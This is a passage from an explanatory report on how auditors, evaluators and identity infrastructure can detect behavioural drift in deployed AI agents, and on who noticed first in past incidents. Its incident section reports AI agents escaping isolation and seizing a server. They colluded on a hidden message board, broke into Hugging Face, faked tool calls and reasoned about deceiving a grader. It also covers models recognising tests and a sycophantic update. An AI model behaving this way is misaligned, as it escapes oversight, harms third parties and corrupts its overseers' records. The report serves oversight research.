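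A verifier can miss drift if its test set-up, like a controller's practice orders, leaves out whatever causes the drift. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is hard to use a test to learn much about behaviour outside the test's setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from a model alone to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

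The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Researchers usually look for signs of it in a model's written reasoning, so they could undercount it in models that reveal less there, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra does.

If an agent always behaves a little better in tests, the verifier will underestimate its skip rate but can still see changes, because the error is the same each time. It is worse if the agent gets better at recognising tests, since this can hide real drift. Suppose the procurement agent skips no quotes when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it does at work. Its true skip rate rises from 2.4% to 3%, while the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%. The skip rate in tests stays at about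 2.4%, so the verifier sees no change. The verifier would still see the larger rise from 1% to 3%, but would measure it as a rise from 1% to 2.4%.

Real orders avoid this problem because the agent has no test to recognise, but their records are the hardest for an outside verifier to get.

### What independence buys, and what threatens it

An independent verifier can keep the baseline, the test questions and the judge away from the agent. It can also combine records that no single party holds. For example, an auditor with the company's orders and the marketplace's quote requests can find the orders for which the marketplace received no second request, even if the agent logged one.

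Without the marketplace's records, the auditor depends on logs the company supplies. If the company leaves out a supplier or a bad month, the auditor may never know. The best protection is a second source the company doesn't control. The next best is a right to draw records directly from the company's systems.

Payment is the most familiar threat to independence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that nobody has settled who will pay evaluators or what business model could support them. A verifier that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the company that pays it. Commercial ties can matter even without a fee. One of the researchers behind *Model Equality Testing* co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test in that study. He disclosed the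 connection, and the team published its code and data, so a sceptic can rerun the audit rather than trust the researchers.

A company can also narrow or withdraw a verifier's access. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token checks that Chauvin and colleagues had been running there. OpenAI may have made the change for reasons unrelated to the checks.

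Informal access depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had breached its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputes that account, according to CNBC.

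A verifier that finds drift usually has to persuade someone else to act. A marketplace can refuse an agent's requests itself, but an auditor can only report to the company or, if its contract allows, to the public. An auditor's right to publish its findings therefore matters almost as much as its access to the evidence.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, NPR reported.

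Anthropic has since gone further, first naming the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's role is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, which seem to support the same view. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer and, for example, hold no shares in it and take no funding from it.

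On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

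Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and so far only METR is in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. OpenAI's commitment is less advanced. In October the company said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would give details within weeks.

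Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. METR is less independent than those inspectors, because Anthropic chose it and could end the agreement, while a bank can't choose its regulator or ask the inspectors to leave. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The final terms give METR more freedom than that report suggested, and its first assessments will show how much is redacted.

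When an agent has drifted at a customer's site, the limits on access matter more than the publication rules. Even METR can't see customer data. If the procurement agent ran on Claude, METR's staff could learn that Anthropic had changed the model and examine how the company had tested the new version. They couldn't look at the agent's orders, so they couldn't tell that second quotes had become rarer. Embedding evaluators at the deployer would solve this, but the commitments so far come from model developers and chip suppliers.

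### Which causes a verifier can catch

Nearly all the measured detection rates are for replaced models, which a verifier can test for without anyone's permission. To detect the other four causes of drift, a verifier has to review the agent's own records. The ratings below for those causes are based on what the records would contain, not on trials. The table has no column for one-off audits because an audit detects none of the five causes unless it is repeated.

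| Cause | Tests through the public interface | Review of the agent's history | Evaluators inside the model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A replaced model | Often, but the test won't show what the new model did to purchasing. | Yes, through its effect on orders, if the records go back far enough. | Yes, but they can't see its effect on a customer's orders. |
| An edited configuration | No. The tests don't use the company's instructions. | Often, through its effect. A configuration hash would also reveal the edit. | No. |
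| Accumulated context or memory | No. | Often, if the reviewer compares many sessions. A certificate for one session will miss it. | No. |
| Changed tools or data | No. | Often. A plausible wrong price needs a second source. | No. |
| Instructions injected by an outsider | No. | Often, if the history keeps the retrieved text and the reviewer recognises the attack. | Rarely. They may find that the model is easy to hijack, but not that someone has hijacked this agent. |

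## Which changes can identity infrastructure detect?

The systems that issue and check an agent's credentials have many chances to notice a change, since a service can check the agent's identity at each contact, but most of these checks cover facts that stay the same while the agent's behaviour drifts. Unlike an auditor, who can only report drift, these systems can act on it by withdrawing a credential, which shuts the agent out of every service that requires it.

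### How an agent proves who it is

The procurement agent could get and present an identity in five steps, most of which come from *AgentDID*:

1. The company registers a decentralized identifier (DID), a name that it can create and control without a central registrar. The identifier leads to a public document that lists the agent's public keys. The company keeps the private key that can change this document and gives the agent a second key for signing everyday messages.
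2. An issuer checks the company's claims about the agent and signs a credential. It might state that the agent belongs to the company, runs a named model and may place orders until 31 December.
3. When the agent contacts the supplier marketplace, the marketplace sends it a new random number. The agent signs the number together with its credential and sends both back. An eavesdropper can't reuse this reply, because the next number will be different.
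4. The marketplace looks up the identifier and checks the signatures of the agent and the issuer. It also confirms that it trusts the issuer, that the credential names this agent and that the credential hasn't expired.
5. If the company ends the agent's authority early, the issuer marks the credential as revoked on a status list, which the marketplace has to consult.

*AgentDID* checks for expiry but not revocation, so the fifth step, the revocation check, comes from *Who is the 'I' in AI?*. All five steps give the same result whether the agent skips 1% or 3% of second quotes.

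Inside the company, the agent's process may have its own credential under SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software in data centres. As *Who is the 'I' in AI?* points out, this credential identifies the machine or container where the process runs, but not the model's weights or the agent's behaviour. With hardware attestation, the chip signs a measurement of the software it has loaded. That could expose a replaced model, but only if whoever runs the model uses such hardware and publishes the measurements. To let more systems use its design, the paper leaves out hardware attestation.

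### Comparing configurations

An edited configuration is the easiest change for identity infrastructure to detect. *KYA* (Know Your Agents; Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that detects such edits. The software collects 18 settings that affect what an agent may do, including its system prompt, model name, tools, access level and degree of human supervision. It leaves out counters and timestamps because they change in normal use. It then puts the settings in a standard format, so their original order doesn't matter, and computes a hash of the result.

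If the hash matches the approved one, nothing more happens. Otherwise the software retrieves the approved settings, lists the fields that differ and prompts the operator to review them. When the engineer shortens the procurement agent's instructions, the list includes the system prompt, and a reviewer can find the missing sentence about second quotes before the agent places another order. CUSUM needs about 700 orders to detect the effect of that edit. However, correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's description would also trigger a review, because the hash doesn't show whether an edit matters.

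The company can sign the approved hash, which lets an outside auditor verify it. The log of later alerts is weaker evidence because anyone who has the secret key needed to check it for tampering can also forge it. Quadri assumes that the operator is honest and leaves outside notarisation of the log to future work.

For each run, the software also records the level of human supervision that the company declared and the level that applied in practice. Quadri gives the hypothetical example of an agent that should share decisions with a person but runs alone 90% of the time. Comparing the two levels could reveal that the procurement agent had stopped passing large contracts to the director, whatever the cause. It wouldn't reveal the skipped quotes, because the agent already places routine orders alone.

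Quadri lists three changes that the hash misses: the provider serves a new model under the same name, a tool returns different data, and the documents the agent searches change. The 18 settings also don't include accumulated memory, so months of notes favouring one supplier would leave the hash unchanged.

### Checking which model is running

A hash of the model's weights would cover the first of those gaps if somebody could compute it while the agent runs. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, May 2025) proposed a much fuller identity for agents, including their origin, capabilities and expected scope of behaviour. According to *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, this design puts a hash of the model in the agent's identity document and relies on trusted issuers to vouch for it. A compromised issuer could therefore vouch for a replaced model, and nothing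 in the design would check which model was running.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* also uses a model hash and can't fully avoid this problem, because outsiders don't have the weights they would need to recompute a deployed model's hash. The paper acknowledges this and checks the agent's behaviour for signs that the model has been replaced.

*AgentDID* tests the model instead of hashing it. Before signing a credential, the issuer sends the agent a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies text from a particular model. The issuer also calls each tool that the agent claims to have and runs a benchmark of its abilities. The issuer runs these tests only when it signs the credential, so if the model changes the next day, the credential remains valid until it expires. The watermark check might also miss a change to a newer model from the same provider, because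 both models might carry the same watermark.

For changes after that point, *AgentDID* adds two checks that a service can run while interacting with the agent. One is a readiness probe, a small task that uses the agent's tools. In the paper's example, the agent summarises a text, looks up the date and computes a hash. The procurement agent would pass this probe as easily after the drift as before, because it can still get a second quote and is just less likely to.

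The other check compares two hashes of the conversation, one computed by the agent and one by the service. It detects when an agent has lost earlier messages, but not when it has lost only its private instructions. When the agent Paul lost its persona, all 21 messages of its test conversation survived, so the hashes would have matched.

| Design | What it records or tests | What happens if the provider silently replaces the model |
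|---|---|---|
| KYA | A hash of 18 settings, compared with the approved hash | The hash stays the same because the model's name does. |
| Model hash in the identity document | A hash of the weights, vouched for by an issuer | The recorded hash is wrong, but outsiders can't tell. |
| AgentDID | The model, tools and abilities at issue; readiness and context at contact | The issuer may notice when it next tests the model. The checks at contact will probably pass. |

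### Linking a record of behaviour to a name

The behavioural fingerprint in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* comes closer to detecting drift. Its comparison rule, which the paper calls a coherence policy, raises an alarm when any measure moves too far from its baseline:

$$|x_a(W) - b_a| > \tau_a$$

Here $x_a(W)$ is the value of measure $a$ over the observation window $W$, $b_a$ is its baseline and $\tau_a$ is the tolerance. In the paper's worked example, a trading agent's response time has a baseline of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds raises an alarm but 230 doesn't.

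The paper proves that this policy will detect a replaced model if the replacement moves any measure beyond its tolerance. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show how often a real replacement would do that, and the paper reports no experiment. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker can escape detection by keeping every measure within its limits. Response time would be a poor measure for the procurement agent, since skipping 2% more second quotes would hardly affect it.

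A short window gives noisy results and more false alarms, while a long one delays detection. The table applies the three-standard-deviation rule to the procurement agent's skipped quotes, using consecutive windows that don't overlap.

| Window | Skips needed for an alarm | False alarms at a 1% skip rate | Detection of a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 orders | 4 | About every five weeks | After about two days on average |
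| 1,000 orders (one week) | 20 | About every six years | 98% likely at the end of the first full week |
| 4,290 orders (30 days) | 63 | Less than once in 30 years | Almost certain at the end of the first full month |

If the skip rate rose only to 1.5%, a 100-order window would raise an alarm 6% of the time, compared with 2% when nothing had changed. The monthly window would raise one 59% of the time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* suggests CUSUM as a better way to set the limits. At the higher threshold used earlier, CUSUM detects the rise to 3% faster than the weekly window and gives fewer false alarms.

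Someone also has to supply the measurements. In one option from *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, the agent signs its own performance figures. A signature shows who reported a figure and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the figure was right.

Another approach is to give each agent a trust score that falls when it misbehaves. Quadri simulated an agent that handed work to a compromised helper. The first agent lost three points each time the helper used a tool outside its approved set. It entered the "risky" range after four such calls and the "blocked" range after twelve. This score wouldn't respond to the procurement agent's drift, because placing an order after one quote uses only approved tools.

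Checking an agent against a written specification can reveal violations that are not obvious from its tool use. *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, a February 2026 paper, proposes a specification, called a contract, that software can enforce while the agent runs. The contract states what must be true before an action, which rules must always hold, what the agent may do and how it should recover from a violation. The procurement agent's contract could forbid a purchase until two quotes are on file.

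That rule would block every purchase for which the agent skipped a quote, starting with the first and including those from before it drifted. The company could still detect the drift by counting blocked purchases, which would rise from about ten a week to thirty if the agent kept trying. An issuer could make the contract part of the agent's identity by putting the contract's hash in the credential. The marketplace would then know which rules the company had promised to enforce, but it would need further evidence that the company was enforcing them.

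### Testing the tools behind an agent

Identity checks can also cover an agent's tools. Public registries list tools that agents can connect to through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. An agent usually chooses among these tools by reading their descriptions. A tool's answers can change while its description and version number stay the same.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests tools in a similar way to how a model is tested for changes. When a registry or company first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test requests and stores the answers. Before a later use, it resends some of those requests and compares the new answers with the stored ones. It chooses the requests secretly so that a malicious tool can't prepare for them. If the answers differ too much, it refuses the tool.

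The number of requests ProbeID needs to detect an altered tool depends on how it compares the answers. For eight altered tools whose changes the stored tests could expose, requiring exact equality let an altered tool through 15.4% of the time with eight requests, 0.6% with 32 and never with 64. A more flexible comparison, which measures how much two answers differ, needed all 512 requests to reject all eight every time. Two other altered tools passed regardless of the number of requests, because none of the stored tests exposed their changes.

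Those blind spots let wrong answers through when Chen and colleagues tried the method with a working agent on 16 tasks. They replaced some tools with versions that gave wrong answers and checked each answer against the original tool. Without ProbeID, the agent received at least one wrong answer in 15 tasks. With ProbeID, it ran up to 512 tests on each tool and still received wrong answers in 9 tasks. All the remaining wrong answers came from two tools. One worked on stored data that the tests had never created, and the other accepted only seven different test requests. The benchmark still counted every task as a success, so a company that monitored only task completion would not have noticed the wrong answers.

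Chen and colleagues also followed 59 real tools for eleven weeks with their software versions fixed. Answers from seven of the tools changed by more than normal variation. Three of those seven gave weather information, which is supposed to change, and another three returned differently worded error messages after the researchers reinstalled the tools. The researchers found no evidence of malice.

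The procurement agent's quotation service is a hard case for ProbeID because correct prices change from day to day. A comparison with last month's prices would raise an alarm whenever a supplier updated its catalogue. The company could test stable features instead, such as whether the service returns the right currency and rejects an invalid part number. These tests would catch some faults, but not a wrong price that looks plausible.

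### How an alarm reaches other organisations

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP, called a "Protocol" before its final version) is an OpenID Foundation standard for sending alerts between organisations. If the company's own monitor detects the rise in skipped quotes, the company's identity provider (the service that manages its logins) ends the agent's session and sends a signed message to every service that subscribes. The marketplace checks the signature and ends its own session with the agent. A message can also report a change in risk level, which would let the marketplace lower the agent's spending limit while the company investigates.

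CAEP passes on alerts but doesn't generate them, and a service that hasn't subscribed to them may keep accepting the agent. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent with open sessions at three services. Revoking its token at the source is only the first step, because each service may have stored a copy of the agent's permissions.

Short credential lifetimes limit the damage when a message doesn't arrive. At 1,000 orders a week, an agent whose credential lasts an hour can place about six more orders after the company stops renewing it. With a 90-day credential, it could place almost 13,000.

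Large orders can also be delayed long enough for a revocation to take effect. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* gives a worked example in which trades above $10,000 are delayed by about 13 minutes. Confirming a revocation on the blockchain that holds the records takes about four minutes, so the owner has about nine minutes to act after the agent submits a trade. The owner there is already investigating an alarm and cancels a $50,000 trade in time.

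A theft in August 2025 shows that access can be revoked before the reason is explained. Attackers stole tokens that let Drift, a chat product made by the software company Salesloft, connect to its customers' Salesforce accounts. The product's name is unrelated to behavioural drift, and the attackers used stolen tokens rather than an agent whose behaviour had changed. Google's threat researchers found that the attackers took customer data from 8 August until at least 18 August.

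On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, which closed that route into every affected customer's account. Cloudflare, one of those customers, wrote that it learned of the breach only on 23 August. For three days it was protected from further theft by this route but didn't know to look for data already taken. A company whose procurement agent was locked out would likewise need to know which orders to check.

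### Does it authenticate only the container?

The main objection to relying on identity infrastructure is Otsuka and colleagues' conclusion, quoted earlier, that current mechanisms authenticate the container and not the content. The Salesloft theft supports this conclusion, because the stolen tokens were valid and the systems that checked them let the attackers in for at least ten days. The procurement agent is an even harder case, because the right agent is using its own credential and has permission to place every order.

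Adding more facts to the credential doesn't fully answer this objection. A configuration hash shows that the instructions haven't changed, but not that the agent follows them. A model hash doesn't show this either, because the same model may behave differently once it has months of new notes. A behavioural fingerprint does describe conduct, but the infrastructure then depends on measurements from the company, the agent or the services the agent uses.

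Defenders of the infrastructure can reply that nobody else can act across organisations. Neither an auditor nor a single marketplace can close the agent's accounts elsewhere. The company can stop its own agent, but that won't stop a copy if someone has copied the agent and its keys to another server. Revoking the keys keeps both out of services that check for revocation.

The infrastructure could also combine evidence that no single service has. Suppose the procurement agent orders from one marketplace and usually gets its second quote from another. Neither marketplace sees both the quote request and the order. If the agent needed a new token for each contact, the company that issued the tokens could see which orders had no matching visit to a second marketplace, and count likely skipped quotes without reading the orders. None of the designs described here does this, and it would fail if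 one token covered many visits.

The reply therefore shows that identity infrastructure can act on drift, but not yet that it can detect it. The infrastructure can spread the response quickly once the company or an auditor finds the drift, but if nobody else is monitoring the agent, it will usually keep accepting the agent's credentials.

### Privacy, cost and concentration of power

A system that can match orders with quote requests would also reveal which suppliers the company uses and when it buys. Publishing a behavioural fingerprint has similar risks. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* warns that competitors could use an agent's response times and decisions to work out its strategy. The paper suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The procurement agent could use one to prove that its skip rate was below 2% without publishing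 its orders. But the proof wouldn't show that the company had included every order in the data.

Checking a configuration hash is almost instant, but live checks take longer. In the tests of *AgentDID*, registering an identifier took about 15 seconds and cost an estimated $0.88. The full exchange at contact took about 13.5 seconds, nearly half of it for identity checks, which were mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. If the procurement agent repeated this exchange for all 1,000 orders, it would add almost four hours of waiting a week. It could check once per session instead, but the marketplace would then have fewer chances to notice a change. ProbeID takes longer with slow tools, where 512 test requests can take several minutes.

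Revoking an agent's credential shuts it out everywhere, so doing it by mistake can be very harmful. If every CUSUM alarm automatically revoked a credential, a company with 150 agents would cut a healthy one off from all its suppliers several times a year, even at the higher threshold. When the evidence is only statistical, lowering the agent's spending limit would be a safer first response.

Decentralized identifiers don't remove this concentration of power. Anyone can create one, but in *AgentDID* each service keeps a list of issuers it trusts. If most marketplaces trusted the same few issuers, those issuers could decide which agents could trade, and a competitor or a government might pressure them to exclude someone.

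Quadri addresses part of this problem by limiting the changes a central service can recommend to companies' risk settings. A recommendation can make a company's settings stricter than the platform's defaults but never looser, and by default the company must approve it. Someone who stole the service's key could therefore cause needless restrictions but couldn't weaken a company's protections below those defaults. Requiring approval gives companies more control but slows the response.

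### Which causes identity infrastructure can catch

As in the earlier tables, the ratings are inferences from what each check covers. The behavioural record is the most useful check for most causes, but the infrastructure needs data from the controller or the services the agent uses to build it.

| Cause | Configuration hash | Live checks at contact | Behavioural record tied to the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
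| A replaced model | No, if the model keeps its name. | Sometimes. Hardware attestation can reveal new weights, but few agents offer it. | Often, if the change affects something it measures. |
| An edited configuration | Yes, with a list of the changed fields. | Only if the credential includes the approved hash and the service can check it against the current settings. | Often, through its effect. |
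| Accumulated context or memory | No. | Rarely. They can reveal lost messages but not a growing preference for one supplier. | Often, if the record goes back far enough. |
| Changed tools or data | Only if the list of tools changes. | Often, if tests like ProbeID's reach the change. | Often, through its effect. |
| Instructions injected by an outsider | No. | Rarely. | Sometimes, if they affect many orders. One bad order won't show up in a rate. |

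## Who noticed first in the incidents on record?

When a deployed model has changed for the worse, users have usually complained before the company's tests showed anything wrong. In the best-documented case of agents acting outside their authority, however, OpenAI's own monitoring picked up early signs, but OpenAI didn't stop the agents. They went on to attack another company, which noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

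Only some of these cases are drift. The others are misconduct, in which agents broke the rules but nobody has shown that they used to behave differently. The misconduct cases are evidence about who notices bad behaviour, and a party can often notice it without any record of how the agent behaved before.

| Case | What happened | Who noticed first, and how | How long the controller took | Did the agent report itself? |
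|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 (drift) | An update made the model flatter its users. | Some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem before launch. Users complained after it. | About three days from the start of the rollout | None known |
| Claude, August to September 2025 (drift) | Three infrastructure faults made answers worse. | Users, through complaints | About three weeks to open an investigation | None known |
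| Claude Code, March to April 2026 (two of three changes are drift) | A lower default effort, a bug that erased reasoning and an instruction to be brief | Users, through complaints | 15 days to fix the bug, four to withdraw the instruction | None known |
| OpenAI's internal server, June to July 2026 (misconduct) | Agents under test took control of the server. | OpenAI's security monitoring, a day later | Nine days to learn that the agents had control | None known |
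| Hugging Face, July 2026 (misconduct) | Agents under test broke into another company's systems. | Hugging Face, through its own security monitoring | Nine days from the start of the intrusion | None known, though their written reasoning was explicit |
| OpenAI's research model, 2026 (arguably drift) | Attempts to get round restrictions became more common during training. | OpenAI, when it reviewed old records | It found the trend only after the intrusion. | None known |

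### An update that users liked in trials

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI had approved the update but not the flattery, which its written specification for the model discourages, so the change counts as drift for the same reason as the engineer's shortened prompt.

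Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good and a trial with a small number of users went well, but none of the tests required for deployment measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on that impression alone. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

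The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI suspects helped make the model more agreeable. OpenAI's trials of new versions use the same kind of rating as one of their measures. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings will push a model towards it, and the ratings in the trial will then make the result look like an improvement. Adding more users to the trial wouldn't have fixed this. The testers' impressions were vaguer but less dependent on user ratings.

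OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users shared screenshots of the model's fawning replies, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the episode. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The product's name stayed the same throughout, and OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

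Users in the trial liked the new version and missed the change, but others helped to expose it by complaining once the version reached everyone. Relying on users to detect drift that pleases them is therefore risky. If the procurement agent skips a quote and the valves arrive sooner as a result, the factory manager may well rate the agent more highly than before.

### Complaints that the tests didn't confirm

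Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers a slower case. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A routine change on 29 August then sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

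Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to unreported conversations, which made it hard to find examples to study.

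Some users were much better placed to notice the first fault than anyone watching Anthropic's averages, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of replies are normally poor and that the wrong server raises this to 50%. A user stuck on that server could detect the change with CUSUM, at the higher threshold used earlier, after about 11 replies. Across all requests, the share of poor replies would rise only from 5% to 5.36%, and CUSUM would need about 69,000 replies to detect it. Anthropic handles far more replies than that, but it would need a reliable way to judge each one.

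The same dilution would hamper an outside verifier. At first, an hourly test through the public interface would have reached a wrong server only about once every five days.

Users' reports also helped after the investigation had begun. Anthropic found one fault in its Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change that caused it on 4 September. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same fault, and reversed the change for that model on 12 September.

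Anthropic changed its testing after these faults, but users were first again in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the agent's default reasoning effort from high to medium so that users wouldn't have to wait so long. It restored the higher setting on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a feature that should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
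- On 16 April it told the agent to keep its messages short, which made its coding worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The first change isn't drift under the definition used here, because Anthropic knew that medium effort gave slightly weaker results, approved it anyway and explained it in an in-product message. Users who objected were therefore disputing a decision. In the other two cases, Anthropic approved the feature or the instruction but not the resulting loss of quality.

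The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were also using different builds from the public one. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, but only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation.

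Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, also measured a change in the agent's work. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but that the symptoms match closely. Her audit is the nearest real counterpart to counting skipped quotes in the procurement agent's log. It compares what the agent did at different times and doesn't need access to the model.

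Anthropic later tested whether a model could have found the bug by reading the code. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 didn't. Reviewing code is a more promising job for a model than noticing the bug's effects on itself, since the bug had erased the reasoning an affected agent would have needed for comparison.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

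In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got round both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same type of test. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an internal server had failed, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident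 response didn't yet know how significant the agents' communication was.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents nine days after it began and 55 days after the sighting in May. A more sensitive detector would have done little to shorten most of that delay, because OpenAI already had alarms. It needed someone who understood what the alarms meant together and had the authority to stop the tests.

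Hugging Face compared activity on its own systems with what it expected to see there, so it did not need to know how OpenAI's agents normally behaved. SecurityBrief UK reports that its monitoring used language models to sort security records and detected the intrusion from a combination of signals. By 13 July Hugging Face had cut off the intruders' access.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected.

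On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its test environment. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the intrusion, and its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible.

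The credentials were valid, as in the Salesloft theft, so checking them wouldn't have exposed the agents. The credentials became useful evidence only when the two companies compared records. So identity information can help trace a known intrusion even if it didn't help detect it.

### What the agents and the outside investigators contributed

OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR after the event. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Those that joined recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but took part because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test. No agent is known to have alerted OpenAI's staff.

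The agents were far more candid in their written reasoning, where they discussed deceiving the automated grader. OpenAI used this reasoning after the incident to reconstruct what had happened. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its methods after learning what to look for. Before the incident, it had focused this kind of monitoring mainly on internal coding work rather than on these tests.

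The two investigations appear to disagree about the reliability of the agents' logs. OpenAI reports that agents tried to manipulate records of tool use, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately saw. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which agents faked some tool calls. The fakes METR saw were small tests, and setting them up left visible traces. OpenAI and METR may have meant different logs or different kinds of interference. Either way, a controller that counts tool calls to detect drift needs to record them somewhere the agent can't reach.

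METR could not have noticed the intrusion first. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August and examined about 1,300 transcripts. The period agreed for review ended on 13 July, and their remit excluded events during training. They provided an independent account of how the agents behaved and why they joined in.

OpenAI came closer to detecting drift in its own review of training. It found that attempts to probe infrastructure outside the permitted area became more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the intrusion. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. A monitor that counted every unauthorised message equally would have missed that increase.

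Whether the rise counts as drift depends on the baseline. Training is meant to change a model, and OpenAI hadn't approved an early version as the standard for later ones. If it had, these increases would be unapproved changes. The intrusion alone doesn't show that the finished agents had changed, since there is no record of them behaving properly in the same test beforehand.

### Why outsiders may be overrepresented

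A company that catches drift before its customers do has little reason to publish it, but may have to explain itself publicly if a customer catches it first. Suppose companies catch 90 of every 100 cases of drift and publish 2% of those, while outsiders catch the other ten and half of those become public. Outsiders would then account for almost three quarters of the published cases. Nobody knows the real proportions, but even a modest difference in how often each group's catches become public could reverse which group appears to catch more drift.

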